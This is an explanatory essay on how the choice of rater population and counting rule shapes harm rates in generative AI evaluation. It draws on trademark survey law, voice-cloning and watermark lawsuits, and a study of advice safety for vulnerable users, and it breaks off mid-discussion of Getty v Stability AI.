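# Whose perception should define harm when evaluating generative AI outputs

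## What a harm rate is and why it needs a named population

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs, or of people's ratings of them, that count as harmful under a stated rule. Developers use harm rates to decide whether a model is fit for release, and researchers use them to compare models. To calculate one, an evaluator typically asks people, called raters, to judge each item in a batch of texts, images or recordings, then counts their judgments.

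For some harms, such as code that leaks passwords, it matters little who the raters are. But when the harm is that an output passes for a real person, misleads people about who is behind it, or offends them, the evidence is how people perceive it, and people differ. For these harms, a rate such as "12% of outputs are offensive" is incomplete unless it names the rater population, the group whose perception the evaluation is meant to measure. That group is seldom identical to the people who did the rating, and the two are easy to confuse.

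### One advertisement, several answers

In August 2025, North Carolina state senator DeAndrea Salvador sued the appliance maker Whirlpool, the marketing group Omnicom and two of its agencies. She alleged that they had used AI to alter her 2018 TED Talk for an advertising campaign, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign* (2025). The two-minute video promoted a scheme to help Brazilians buy energy-efficient appliances. In Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025), Salvador says the video made her seem to say things she hadn't. Judges at the Cannes Lions advertising festival had given it two honours. A Whirlpool spokesperson said company officials hadn't known of the alteration, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

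Suppose an evaluator had put this video in a test set and asked whether it impersonates anybody. Whirlpool's officials, by their own account, would have thought it was genuine and marked nothing. Most Brazilian viewers had presumably never heard Salvador speak, so they couldn't have noticed anything wrong with her voice. Her family know how she talks and might catch a sentence she would never say. A safety reviewer with a written rule against synthetic speech in a real person's voice would mark the clip on learning how the agency made it, whether or not it seemed genuine. Nobody ran this test, so these answers are guesses, but they are plausible, and they would put the harm rate for this single item anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on who judged it.

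A dispute over Google's NotebookLM, a tool that generates podcast-like audio summaries, provides some real answers. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, alleges in *Greene v. Google* (2026) that the company used his voice without permission when developing the tool. According to TheWrap, he learned of it when friends wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice. Google says a paid professional actor recorded the tool's voice, according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026). Greene's side also cites a forensic software company that compared the voices and, PC Gamer reports, gave a confidence rating of 53–60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that his voice was used in training.

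These answers don't contradict each other. An actor may have recorded the voice, and Greene's friends may still hear Greene in it. The friends were reacting to whom the voice sounds like, Google was talking about whose voice was recorded, and the forensic company was estimating what went into the training data. An evaluator who wants a harm rate has to choose one of these questions before choosing whom to ask.

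### Impersonation, confusion and offence

Impersonation occurs when people take an output to be, or to come from, a particular real person. The natural question to ask a rater is "Whose voice is this?", but a rater who has never heard the person can only guess.

Confusion is a mistaken belief about who made, approved or licensed an output. Trademark lawyers have measured it for decades, and one of their standard survey designs is the Eveready format, named after a 1976 case. According to National Law Review's *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026), respondents see a single product, mark or advertisement and say who they think makes it, who has endorsed it and who is affiliated with it. They don't see the rival product alongside it, so the survey tests whether the rival comes to mind unprompted.

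An output causes offence when someone finds it demeaning, hateful or otherwise objectionable. To measure offence, the evaluator asks raters "Does this offend you?" or sometimes "Would this offend other people?", and the same rater can answer the two questions differently.

The three harms can occur separately. Greene's friends thought they heard Greene, which is impersonation. They also wondered about a licence, which would become confusion if they settled on the wrong answer. A listener who knows that a singer's voice in an advertisement is synthetic can still wrongly believe that the singer approved it, which is confusion without impersonation. Someone who recognises nobody and believes nothing false can still find the script insulting. A single "harmful: yes/no" box combines all three harms, and raters will differ partly because they are answering different questions.

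### From a population to a percentage

Getting from a decision about whose perception counts to a harm rate takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The fullest account of these steps is in *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), part of a manual for American judges, who have to decide which surveys to believe. It starts with the target population, also called the universe in law, which is all the people whose perceptions the survey is meant to represent. One case it describes concerned software that police departments buy for handling digital evidence. The expert should have surveyed potential purchasers in law enforcement, but instead surveyed people who used photographs in their police work and had no influence on buying the software. A larger sample of the same people would not have fixed this error.

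The evaluator next needs a list of people they can reach, which survey researchers call the sampling frame. It almost never matches the population exactly. It may be under-inclusive, leaving out people whose views count, or over-inclusive, taking in people whose views are irrelevant. Diamond and colleagues consider under-inclusion generally worse. Their example is a survey of spectators and participants at running events, offered as evidence of how well buyers of running shoes recognised a design. The people surveyed knew far more about shoe brands than the ordinary buyer, so the survey overstated recognition by an amount nobody could determine. An evaluator can correct an over-inclusive frame by dropping the irrelevant answers, but only if they have recorded which respondents belong to the population.

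AI evaluations often sample from whoever has signed up to a crowdwork site. That might be adequate for measuring the general public's taste. But when the question is whether a voice sounds like David Greene, it leaves out nearly everyone who could tell, unless the evaluator screens for people who have listened to him.

The evaluator draws a sample from the frame. Even a random sample will differ from the population by chance, but statisticians can estimate how large the difference is likely to be. Diamond and colleagues imagine a survey of 400 randomly chosen dentists, 20% of whom wrongly believe that the makers of Colgate also produce a toothpaste called Goldgate. The margin of error is plus or minus 4 percentage points. Surveying more dentists would shrink that margin, but it would not fix nonresponse error, which occurs when the people who decline to answer differ from those who agree.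 If the people most upset by a kind of output are also the least willing to look at it, the measured harm rate will be too low at any sample size.

Choosing the right population and sampling it well are separate tasks. Thornburg (2005), in *Trademark Surveys*, reports that courts examine both, and quotes the warning that "if the wrong persons are asked, the results are likely to be irrelevant", even if the questions are proper. The margin of error for a harm rate covers only chance variation in who was sampled. A random sample of ten thousand American adults can precisely estimate what American adults think, but that estimate doesn't help if the output is going to teenagers in Brazil.

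The last step is the counting rule, which turns individual ratings into a rate. An evaluator can report the share of all ratings that are "harmful", the share of outputs that most raters mark as harmful, or the share that at least one rater marks as harmful. These rates can differ greatly even when they are calculated from the same ratings.

### Controls and net rates

Some people will say yes to almost anything. Diamond and colleagues cite research in which this tendency inflated answers to yes/no and agree/disagree questions by about 10%. Other people guess, or answer from a belief they held before they saw the item. To measure how often raters say yes for these reasons, an evaluator randomly assigns some raters to the tested item and the others to a control, which is as similar as possible but lacks the feature under test. The net rate is the tested item's rate minus the control's.

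If 40% of people who see a commercial come away believing a false claim, and 8% of those who see it with the claim cut out believe it too, the commercial's net effect is 32 percentage points. In one trademark case that Diamond and colleagues cite, roughly half of the apparent confusion had nothing to do with the disputed product. In the test group, 51.9% appeared confused, but so did 26.5% of the control group, leaving a net effect of 25.4 percentage points.

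A survey in a dispute over the name "Voice of America" used a good control. The US government's broadcaster objected to a private website called thevoiceofamerica.com. According to National Law Review, the expert showed some respondents that site and others a version under a different name. For a cloned voice, the equivalent control would be the same script at the same audio quality, in a synthetic voice that resembles nobody the raters know. If the control voice also resembles the speaker, both rates will be high and the net rate will shrink towards zero, even though the clone is just as deceptive.

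A control doesn't correct for a badly chosen population, because both rates come from the same raters. Diamond and colleagues give the example of dentists. If experienced dentists react differently to the name Goldgate than inexperienced ones do, an experiment that includes only inexperienced dentists gives a biased result, even with random assignment. With voices, the obvious concern is familiarity. People who have never heard Greene should recognize neither the clone nor the control, so an evaluator could run a flawless experiment on them and report a net impersonation rate of about zero.

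### Weights, votes and a release limit

When a population contains groups that react differently, its overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's weight × group's rate)

The weights add up to 1. In an invented case, one group makes up 20% of the public, and its members on average mark 30% of a model's outputs as harmful. Everyone else marks 10%. The developer has promised not to release a model whose harm rate is above 15%.

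| Whose view, and how counted | Working | Harm rate | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, each group weighted by its size | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% | 14% | pass |
| The two groups weighted equally | 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% | 20% | fail |
| The smaller group alone | 1 × 30% | 30% | fail |
| The public, majority vote on each output | no output marked by more than half | 0% | pass |

The model and each person's opinion of it are the same in every row, yet the developer can pass or fail the model just by choosing whom to count and how. At these rates, the weighted average crosses the limit when the smaller group's weight reaches 25%, so people who argue over whether that group's weight should be 20% or 30% are in effect arguing over whether to release the model.

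The majority-vote rate is 0% if the marks are spread evenly, so that every output draws a mark from 30% of the smaller group and 10% of everyone else. Only 14% of the public then objects to each output, far short of a majority. On the same marks, a rule that counts an output as soon as one person objects would give 100%. The majority-vote rate can be higher if the marks are concentrated on fewer outputs. Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, everyone in the smaller group marks the same 26 plus 4 others, and the rest of the public spreads all its marks evenly over those 26. The groups' rates are still 30% and 10%, but about 51% of the public now objects to each of the 26, so the majority-vote rate is 26%. Calculating a majority-vote rate therefore requires the marks for each output, not just each group's rate.

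Weights can also be wrong by accident. If the smaller group happens to supply 40% of the raters, the raw rate is 18%, and the model fails a limit it would have passed if the raters had matched the population. The standard correction in survey research is to give each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. Here the weights are 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the smaller group and 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 for everyone else, which brings the rate back to 14%. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI training data.

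Eckman and colleagues used 3,000 tweets to simulate the effect of an unbalanced rater pool. Their simulated population was split evenly between people quicker and people slower to call a tweet offensive, but they over-recruited raters from the slower half. The share of ratings marked offensive fell below that of a balanced pool, and duplicating the underrepresented group's ratings restored it. Classifiers trained on the unbalanced ratings were worse at predicting what proportion of people would object to a tweet. Their accuracy on yes/no labels hardly differed, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

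Diamond and colleagues describe three limits of weighting. It requires knowing each group's true share of the population. It also doesn't add raters, so if a group has forty raters, its margin of error still depends on forty, even when each is weighted at 1.5. And if those forty are unusual members of their group, counting them more heavily distorts the result more. Evaluators also have to choose a population before they can look up any group's share of it.

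A harm rate can weight outputs as well as people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) defines the rate for an online platform as the share of all views that go to violating items. If one item in ten breaks the rules but draws half the views, the rate is 50%, whereas counting each item once would give 10%. This is a sensible measure of what users encounter, but it assumes a single yes or no for each item under a written policy, so any disagreement between raters must be settled before the rate is calculated.

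Arithmetic can't choose the population or the rule. Five positions compete over whose perception should count:

- Ask the people who will actually meet the output.
- Judge it as a reasonable person would, a legal yardstick that need not match any particular group's reactions.
- Ask the people whom the output depicts, imitates or is about.
- Rely on trained experts, whether in the subject or in applying a written safety policy.
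- Keep several populations apart and report a rate for each.

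## The case for asking the people who will meet the output

American trademark law offers an argument for asking the people who will meet the output. Buyers use a brand name to identify who is responsible for a product, and a misleading name does harm when somebody relies on it in deciding what to buy. People who would never buy the product may be just as confused, but their confusion has no consequences. A survey meant to show that a name misleads people should therefore sample those deciding whether to buy the product. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2013 ruling that applies the same reasoning to advertising, where courts must look to the person whom the advertisement addresses.

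People who face a decision also tend to know different things from people who don't. Diamond and colleagues point out that prospective purchasers may know more about a type of product than other consumers do. That knowledge can protect them from a mistake or, as one of the cases below suggests, lead them into it, so an evaluator can't assume that other people would give the same answers. American courts accordingly want surveys of real prospective buyers, whereas the English court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* judged confusion from the perspective of a notional average consumer.

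### Forward and reverse confusion

A trademark dispute usually involves two businesses with similar names: the senior user, which used the name first, and the junior user, which came later. In ordinary, or forward, confusion, customers who want the senior user's product buy the junior user's by mistake. The people to survey are therefore potential buyers of the junior user's product, according to SGR Law's *Comments on Use of Survey Evidence in Trademark Litigation*, a law firm's summary of American practice.

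Reverse confusion occurs when the newcomer is so much better known that customers take the senior user's goods for the newcomer's. Big O, a tyre dealer, had a tyre called "Big Foot" when Goodyear began advertising one called "Bigfoot". More than a dozen witnesses testified that, after seeing a Goodyear commercial, they were confused about who made Big O's tyres. The smaller firm loses control of its own reputation, even though nobody is trying to pass off a product as somebody else's. The mistake affects decisions about the senior user's goods, so the senior user's customers are the people to survey.

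The dispute over David Greene's voice could involve either kind of confusion. If people listening to a NotebookLM summary believe Greene licensed his voice to Google, that is forward confusion, and the evaluator should sample likely NotebookLM listeners. If people who hear Greene on the radio take him for Google's synthetic host, or assume he works for Google, that is reverse confusion, and the evaluator should sample Greene's audience. Both surveys would use the same two voices, but a low rate of confusion in one would be weak evidence about the rate in the other.

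### Who the courts wanted in the sample

The rule can make a great deal of evidence irrelevant. In *Hutchinson v. Essence Commc'ns, Inc* (1991), a rapper who performed as Essence faced a trademark claim from the publisher of *Essence*, a magazine for young black women. The publisher filled hundreds of pages of trial transcript with evidence of the magazine's success, including a readership of more than 4 million. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the only relevant population was potential purchasers of the junior user's goods or services, meaning people who listen to rap, live or recorded, and people who buy the recordings. This excluded loyal readers who never listened to rap. The question was whether the relevant population would think the publisher sponsored or promoted the rapper. The court found no evidence that the public connected the publisher's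 name with music, so it counted the strength of the mark in the rapper's favour.

*Amstar v. Domino's Pizza* (1980) shows how the wrong sample can inflate a rate. Amstar, which made Domino sugar, objected to the pizza chain's name. It surveyed women who were at home during the day and did most of their household's grocery shopping, in ten cities, eight of which had no Domino's Pizza outlet. These women had seen the sugar in shops for years and had barely come across the pizza, so they were likely to think of sugar when they heard the name. The chain's main customers were young, single men at college. The appeals court found both Amstar's survey and one run by Domino's substantially defective because, as Diamond and colleagues put it, they systematically left out parts of the relevant population. The pizza chain won the appeal.

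A survey can also go wrong by sampling people who have already made the decision it is meant to study. In *Universal City Studios v. Nintendo* (1984), the film studio argued that the arcade game Donkey Kong would make people think of its King Kong films. It commissioned telephone interviews with 150 managers and owners of arcades, bowling alleys and restaurants that already had the machine, and 18% said they thought the game had the film-makers' approval. The appeals court objected that the studio should have asked people who were considering buying or leasing a machine. It also found the question leading and upheld judgment for Nintendo. *Trademark Survey Evidence* (Thornburg, 2005) describes a later case with the same fault, in which an appeals court distrusted the office-supplies company Avery Dennison's market research because it covered the company's former customers instead of all potential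 buyers of such products. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it recruits raters from a chatbot's existing users to learn how newcomers will react.

The person who faces the decision is harder to identify when a product is sold through intermediaries. *Marketquest Group, Inc. v. Societe Bic, S.A. et al* (2018) concerned customised promotional goods, such as pens printed with a company's name. Suppliers like Marketquest and BIC sell to distributors, who sell to the companies that want the goods. Marketquest owned the mark "ALL-IN-ONE" and alleged reverse confusion over a BIC subsidiary's catalogue with "All in ONE" on its cover. BIC's expert surveyed the companies that buy from distributors. He showed respondents Marketquest's website and then parts of four catalogues, including the disputed one, and asked whether they connected any of the catalogues with the website. He found a potential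 confusion rate of 4.7%.

Marketquest replied that its customers were the distributors, and that the expert should have surveyed them. BIC's expert thought this would make no difference, because if ordinary buyers weren't confused, the more sophisticated distributors were unlikely to be. Marketquest had a good answer to this plausible argument. It said distributors knew that BIC often acquired small suppliers and featured them as sub-brands on its catalogue covers. That knowledge could itself cause confusion. A distributor who saw "All in ONE" on a BIC catalogue might conclude that BIC had bought Marketquest, whereas an office manager ordering pens would not.

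The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California accepted that leaving out distributors made the survey less useful, but admitted the survey as evidence anyway. Marketquest promoted its goods to the final buyers through its website and catalogues, and those buyers ultimately chose the products, even if a distributor placed the order. The court left the jury to decide how much weight to give the survey, and said the jury might reasonably give it little or none.

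In *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Walgreen Co* (2013), McNeil, which sold Zyrtec, opposed the pharmacy chain Walgreens' attempt to register "Wal-Zyr" as the name of an allergy medicine. Walgreens' expert reported that only 3–3.5% of survey respondents were confused. McNeil objected that women aged 35 to 49 made up just 15% of the sample, although they were the typical buyers of such medicines, and that nobody had recorded whether they had children.

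McNeil's objection matters only if these women respond differently from other buyers. Suppose, using invented figures, that they make 60% of purchases and 10% of them are confused, compared with 2% of other buyers. A sample in which they are 15% gives a confusion rate of 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 3.2%, about what Walgreens' expert found. Weighting them by their share of purchases gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%, more than twice as much. McNeil had no survey of its own to show whether their confusion rate differed from that of other buyers.

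The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which decides such disputes within the US Patent and Trademark Office, held that McNeil's objections affected the survey's weight but did not justify excluding it. The Board then gave the survey little weight, mainly for other reasons. The expert had counted respondents as confused only if they named Zyrtec, McNeil or its parent, Johnson & Johnson. Many had named some other medicine brand, which could mean they thought a brand manufacturer made Wal-Zyr. The Board also thought many answers showed that respondents didn't know who makes medicines, which doesn't mean they weren't confused. It ruled for McNeil.

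### When a bad sample sinks a survey

When a survey's universe is badly chosen, a judge can exclude the survey or admit it and give it less weight. Diamond and colleagues say that a court should exclude a survey whose respondents don't substantially reflect the characteristics of the relevant population. Lesser defects should reduce the survey's weight.

Their examples show roughly where the line falls. In a 2022 case about refrigerators for recreational vehicles, the court excluded a survey of consumers because the maker sold to vehicle manufacturers and dealers. The situation in *Marketquest* was similar, except that Marketquest also advertised to the final buyers. Another court excluded a survey about gunpowder brands that the plaintiff had handed out at its own promotional booth at a shooting tournament. In a dispute between the restaurant chains Hooters and Winghouse, the survey included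 no women, though women were nearly a third of Hooters' customers, and the judge called the method "patently flawed". In 2003, a federal district court excluded a reverse-confusion survey in a dispute between banks, citing problems with the population the survey was designed to cover.

Some of the variation comes from where the parties sue. Thornburg reported in 2005 that the appeals court for the western states almost never let judges exclude a survey for technical defects, whereas most other circuits did exclude such surveys. *Marketquest* was a California case and followed the lenient approach. Courts agree much more about whom to survey than about the penalty for surveying the wrong people. Brown, Brison and Batista (2019), in *An Empirical Examination of Consumer Survey Use in Trademark Litigation*, studied 843 federal cases from 2007 to 2017. They found parties used surveys less often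 than earlier research suggested they should, and describe the courts' treatment of surveys as inconsistent.

An AI evaluator can use the same distinction. If a developer tests cloned voices on people who have never heard the speakers, the impersonation rate should be excluded. If the developer tests them on people who know the speakers but are on average ten years younger than the likely audience, the rate is still somewhat useful, and the evaluator should report whether the age gap probably raises or lowers it.

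### How much confusion is enough

Courts have no fixed threshold for the share of survey respondents who must be confused. J. Thomas McCarthy's trademark treatise, which American judges often cite, describes results of 25–50% as solid support for a finding that confusion is likely, and notes that results below 10% can be evidence that it is unlikely. The 4.7% in *Marketquest* falls in the range that the court described as typically "de minimis", or too small to matter.

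These are rules of thumb with exceptions on both sides. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board cites a 1973 case over the piano names Steinway and Steinweg, in which a rate of 8.5% supported a finding of likely confusion. Walgreens lost the Wal-Zyr case even though the highest rate anyone could get from the survey was 6.9%, before deducting the control group's rate. The names were similar, and the products were the same kind of medicine, often on the same shelf. The Board added that avoiding mistakes about medicines is especially important because they can have serious consequences.

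A percentage from trademark law is therefore a poor threshold for releasing an AI system. Courts weigh a survey together with other evidence, and they treat a given rate of confusion as more serious when a mistake is dangerous. The harm may be small if 5% of people mistake a synthetic narrator for a minor actor, but if scammers use a cloned voice to impersonate a bank and 5% of people believe it, a million calls would deceive 50,000 people.

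### The prompt-writer and the recipient

The person who might act on a mistaken belief about an AI output is often not the person who requested it. Someone who tells a voice generator to read a script in David Greene's voice knows that the result is synthetic, but a friend who receives the audio file may not. If an evaluator asks prompt-writers whether the clip fooled them, the impersonation rate will be about 0% however good the clone is, even though the same clip might fool half of its recipients.

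A 1955 trademark case, *Mastercrafters v. Vacheron*, involved this problem. A company sold a cheap clock that looked like an expensive one. Its customers knew what they were buying, but the appeals court reasoned that some of them wanted the clock because visitors to their homes would take it for the expensive model. A survey of buyers would have found almost no confusion, because the people the clock misled were the visitors.

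An evaluation that shows raters the prompt next to the output puts them in the prompt-writer's position. A rater who has just read "write an email that looks as if it's from my landlord" can't judge whether the email would have fooled them. To measure what happens to recipients, the evaluator should hide the prompt and any on-screen label that disappears when somebody forwards the output. The output should also reach raters as it would in life, for example as a voice message among other voice messages. SGR Law similarly advises that trademark surveys are more persuasive the more closely they approximate the conditions in which an ordinary buyer would encounter the mark.

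Some outputs mislead people indirectly, through someone else who has been misled. Diamond and colleagues describe a 1990 case about lamps in which a researcher posing as a customer questioned the staff of lighting shops, some of whom named the wrong manufacturer. Salespeople aren't the buying public, but the judge was willing to infer from their answers that consumers would be confused, since customers would probably rely on the staff. A journalist who believes a synthetic recording is real is in a similar position, and can mislead many readers who never hear it. A survey that counts the journalist as one listener among thousands therefore understates the damage.

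The person who chooses a product may also differ from the person who uses it. Diamond and colleagues list a survey from a 1981 dispute over toys among those with the wrong universe, because it questioned children who used the product instead of parents who bought it. For a talking AI toy, the right respondents depend on the harm. If the concern is whether the packaging implies that a television company approved the toy, the survey should ask parents. But if the concern is that the child thinks a real person is speaking, asking the parents would repeat the prompt-writer error.

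Offence needs a different justification, because the trademark argument relies on a decision that a mistake could distort. Someone who finds an output demeaning may have no decision to make. The harm, if it is one, happens when they read or hear the output. The case for asking recipients is then that they will have that experience, and a rater who will never encounter the output in real use can only supply a substitute for it.

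### The same advice for different people

The best evidence that harm scores depend on who receives an output concerns advice, which can cause harm when someone acts on it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers with and without information about the person receiving them. They used posts on the discussion site Reddit to write 48 health and personal finance questions that anybody might ask, such as how to lose weight without a gym. They then collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of the time.

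To describe possible recipients, the researchers recruited people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advising. These professionals wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, including details such as income, debt, health and family. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe) in two passes, one with only the question and answer and one with a client's profile as well.

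| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

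For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, although the advice was the same. A developer that required an average of at least 4 would pass every model in both subjects without the profiles, but none for this group.

One answer explained how to lose weight through a calorie deficit, with weekly weighing and regular waist measurements. It scored 5 out of 7 when rated without a user profile. The profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Kempermann and colleagues argue that the weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse for her, and the advice to see a professional about any history of disordered eating came only at the end. Their financial example is weaker because they fault an answer for telling a man with credit card debt to put an inheritance in a savings account, although the answer also told him to pay off high-interest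 debt.

The size of the drop calls for some caution because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. They also changed the judge's instructions between the two passes by more than adding the profile. With a profile, the judge could score one point higher than the usual rules suggested for a well-resourced user, and one point lower for a user with many constraints. That instruction could account for all of the improvement for low-vulnerability clients, 0.1 to 0.7 points, and up to about half of the drop for highly vulnerable ones. The rest of the drop is harder to dismiss, and it appears for all three models in both subjects.

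Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get safer advice if they told the model about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, chosen using either professionals' rankings of what mattered for safety or ordinary users' rankings of what they would be likely to mention. The choice of ranking made no significant difference. With the five facts that professionals ranked highest, the gap between the two passes for highly vulnerable clients shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. So disclosure helped, but an evaluator who ignored the recipient would still have overrated the advice.

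This supports specifying who the recipient is, which is only part of the case for asking them. No actual client rated anything, and the teenager in the example might well have called the diet plan helpful. The recipient's reaction is the evidence when the harm is a mistaken belief about who is speaking, but the recipient may be among the last to foresee a relapse three months later. The experiment also treats the person who types the question as the person who acts on the answer. That is reasonable for personal advice, but it means the experiment doesn't measure how prompt-writers differ from later recipients.

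### Audiences that nobody can list in advance

A developer testing a general-purpose model before release doesn't know who will meet its outputs. Trademark cases involve a milder version of this problem, since the relevant buyers are often prospective. Walgreens applied to register Wal-Zyr before it started using the name. Because the application placed no limits on where the medicine would be sold, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board presumed it would be sold through all the ordinary channels for allergy medicines, not just Walgreens' own stores.

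The same presumption would work for AI. If a developer restricts a voice model to licensed audiobook publishers and enforces the restriction, it should only have to test the model on audiobook listeners. If anyone can use the model for anything, the developer should have to test it on the ordinary range of recipients, including people who get unexpected phone calls. This is also fair to developers, who can reduce the testing required by restricting the release.

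Such a broad presumption can become unmanageable. Kempermann and colleagues concede that there may be too many combinations of users and situations to cover, and they suggest giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but it doesn't produce an overall harm rate, because testing only the most vulnerable people doesn't show how common they are. Kempermann and colleagues also propose learning from records of real conversations, including ones that users donate. These records would show who asks for advice and how. They would help much less with impersonation, because a chat log ends when the user copies the output, before it reaches the recipients.

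The developer's first estimate of the audience will be a guess, so it should be explicit enough for others to correct. If raters' ages, languages and familiarity with the speaker are recorded, an evaluator can reweight their answers when the real audience turns out to be different.

### People harmed without being an audience

Bystanders are a more serious problem for this position. SGR Law notes that confusion among people who aren't buyers, such as the visitors who admired the clock, may be relevant in a trademark case. An evaluator can include such bystanders by widening the population sampled. An employer who happens to hear a fake recording of a job applicant wasn't its intended audience but may make a decision because of it, so the reason for sampling intended recipients applies equally to the employer.

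The argument for asking the people who will meet an output doesn't cover people who are harmed by an output they never meet, or who meet it and aren't deceived. DeAndrea Salvador knew she hadn't said what the Whirlpool video had her saying. She objects to what somebody did with her voice and her words, and no sample of the Brazilian viewers would include her. If those viewers had never heard of her, even an excellent survey of them might find that nobody recognised her or was offended, which wouldn't answer her complaint.

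## The case for a reasonable person's view

Judges often decide whether something is misleading by asking how a reasonable person would understand it, rather than by counting how many people it misled. The law sets how much that person knows and how carefully they look. An evaluator who adopted this standard would ask whether a reasonably careful listener would mistake a synthetic voice for David Greene's, regardless of what share of an actual panel did.

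The main reason to judge harm by a reasonable person's perception is that a harm rate can stop people from making or publishing things. Somebody will misunderstand almost any output. If every misunderstanding counts in full, developers have to suppress a lot of material that would mislead no attentive person, including obvious satire. A reasonable-person standard makes the audience responsible for taking ordinary care. Developers can also apply it before release, when there may be no audience to sample.

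### The average consumer

UK and EU trade mark law has a detailed version of this standard, called the average consumer. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judge Joanna Smith applied it to AI-generated images. The law deems the average consumer to be "reasonably well informed and reasonably circumspect", where circumspect means careful.

Smith relied on an earlier ruling in a dispute between the supermarkets Lidl and Tesco, where the Court of Appeal called the average consumer both a legal construct and a "normative benchmark". The construct excludes people who are ill-informed or careless, as well as specialists and people who are excessively careful. It is a benchmark because courts use it to balance the interests of trade mark owners, their competitors and consumers. When judges decide how careful the average consumer is, they therefore also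 decide, in part, how much protection people should get.

The word "average" is misleading because the average consumer stands for people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and social groups, who may perceive the same sign differently. The term doesn't mean one imaginary person or a mathematical mean, and courts apply no statistical test. A court can find infringement even if many of these people would not be confused, provided a "significant proportion" would be. If a clip fools 30% of reasonably careful listeners, evaluators using a majority vote would record no harm, but a court could well find confusion.

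Two other features of the average consumer are useful to an evaluator. The average consumer pays more attention to some kinds of product than to others, and rarely sees two marks side by side, so they compare the one in front of them with an imperfect memory of the other. A rater who hears a cloned voice right after a real recording can catch differences that a listener relying on memory would miss.

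The average consumer must also know the trade mark, encounter the disputed sign and be likely to rely on it. The standard therefore starts from a particular audience and then leaves out members who take more or less than ordinary care. The bigger difference from the American survey cases is that, when a case concerns ordinary goods and services, an English judge may use common sense and experience to decide what the average consumer would think, without a survey or consumer testimony.

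### What Stable Diffusion's users would believe

Getty Images licenses photographs, and the previews on its websites carry a Getty Images or iStock watermark, which is removed when a customer buys a licence. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on pictures that included watermarked ones, and some of its outputs had imitation watermarks, ranging from an illegible smear to a close copy. Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims but still argued that the imitation watermarks infringed its trade marks.

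The two sides agreed on three classes of average consumer, defined by how people obtained the images. Downloaders ran the model on their own computers. Developer-platform users wrote code that sent requests to Stability's servers. DreamStudio users typed a prompt on a website. Smith made separate findings about what each class would understand.

| Class of user | Technical knowledge | Why the watermark appears | What a significant proportion would believe |
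|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaders | Skilled | A significant proportion would know | Getty has some link with Stability, such as a licence to train on its images |
| Developer-platform users | Good, but less than downloaders | A significant proportion would know | The same |
| DreamStudio users | None needed | A significant proportion would not know | Getty supplied the image, licensed the training or has some other economic link |

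The technically skilled users knew that a model reproduces patterns in its training data, so they were unlikely to think Getty had supplied the picture. But they could know that Stability trained the model on Getty's pictures without knowing whether Getty had agreed to it. Smith found confusion likely in all three classes of user. An evaluator who asked only "Is this a genuine Getty photograph?" would have concluded that the skilled users weren't confused and missed their mistake about the licence.

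Getty and Stability also disagreed about how closely users look at the images. Getty argued that members of the public give them little attention. Stability argued that people who write their own prompts give the images the highest degree of attention. Smith thought everybody would give them at least moderate attention and some would give them a lot.

Stability's terms made users responsible for the outputs. Stability argued that a circumspect consumer reads the terms, even if few real people do. It relied on a 2025 case about Morley's, a chain of fried-chicken shops, in which the trial judge had taken into account late-night customers, many of them drunk. The Court of Appeal held that this was an error because drunk people are by definition not reasonably circumspect.

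Smith rejected the comparison. Downloaders had to follow a link to find the licence, its terms were extremely dense, and nobody asked them to confirm that they had read it. She held that the significant proportion who wouldn't read it would still be reasonably careful people. DreamStudio users had to accept the terms of service, so she assumed they would at least skim them but probably forget the details. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that a reasonable-person test would excuse a misleading output because of a buried disclaimer.

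Smith's ruling on confusion covers only three example images with clear watermarks. Stable Diffusion produces a different image each time, so she refused to assume that other watermarks would confuse people, and she called the number of similar ones generated by UK users "unknowable". CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes the infringing watermarks as isolated and historic. An evaluator can't derive a harm rate from the ruling, because it finds confusion for three outputs but doesn't include a total number of outputs to compare them with.

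### People who are only shown the image

Getty proposed a fourth class consisting of members of the public with little or no technical skill. Some might have asked another person to download the model, and others might have seen an image that a friend or colleague showed them. Proponents of the audience position most want to include this second group of recipients, but Smith left them out.

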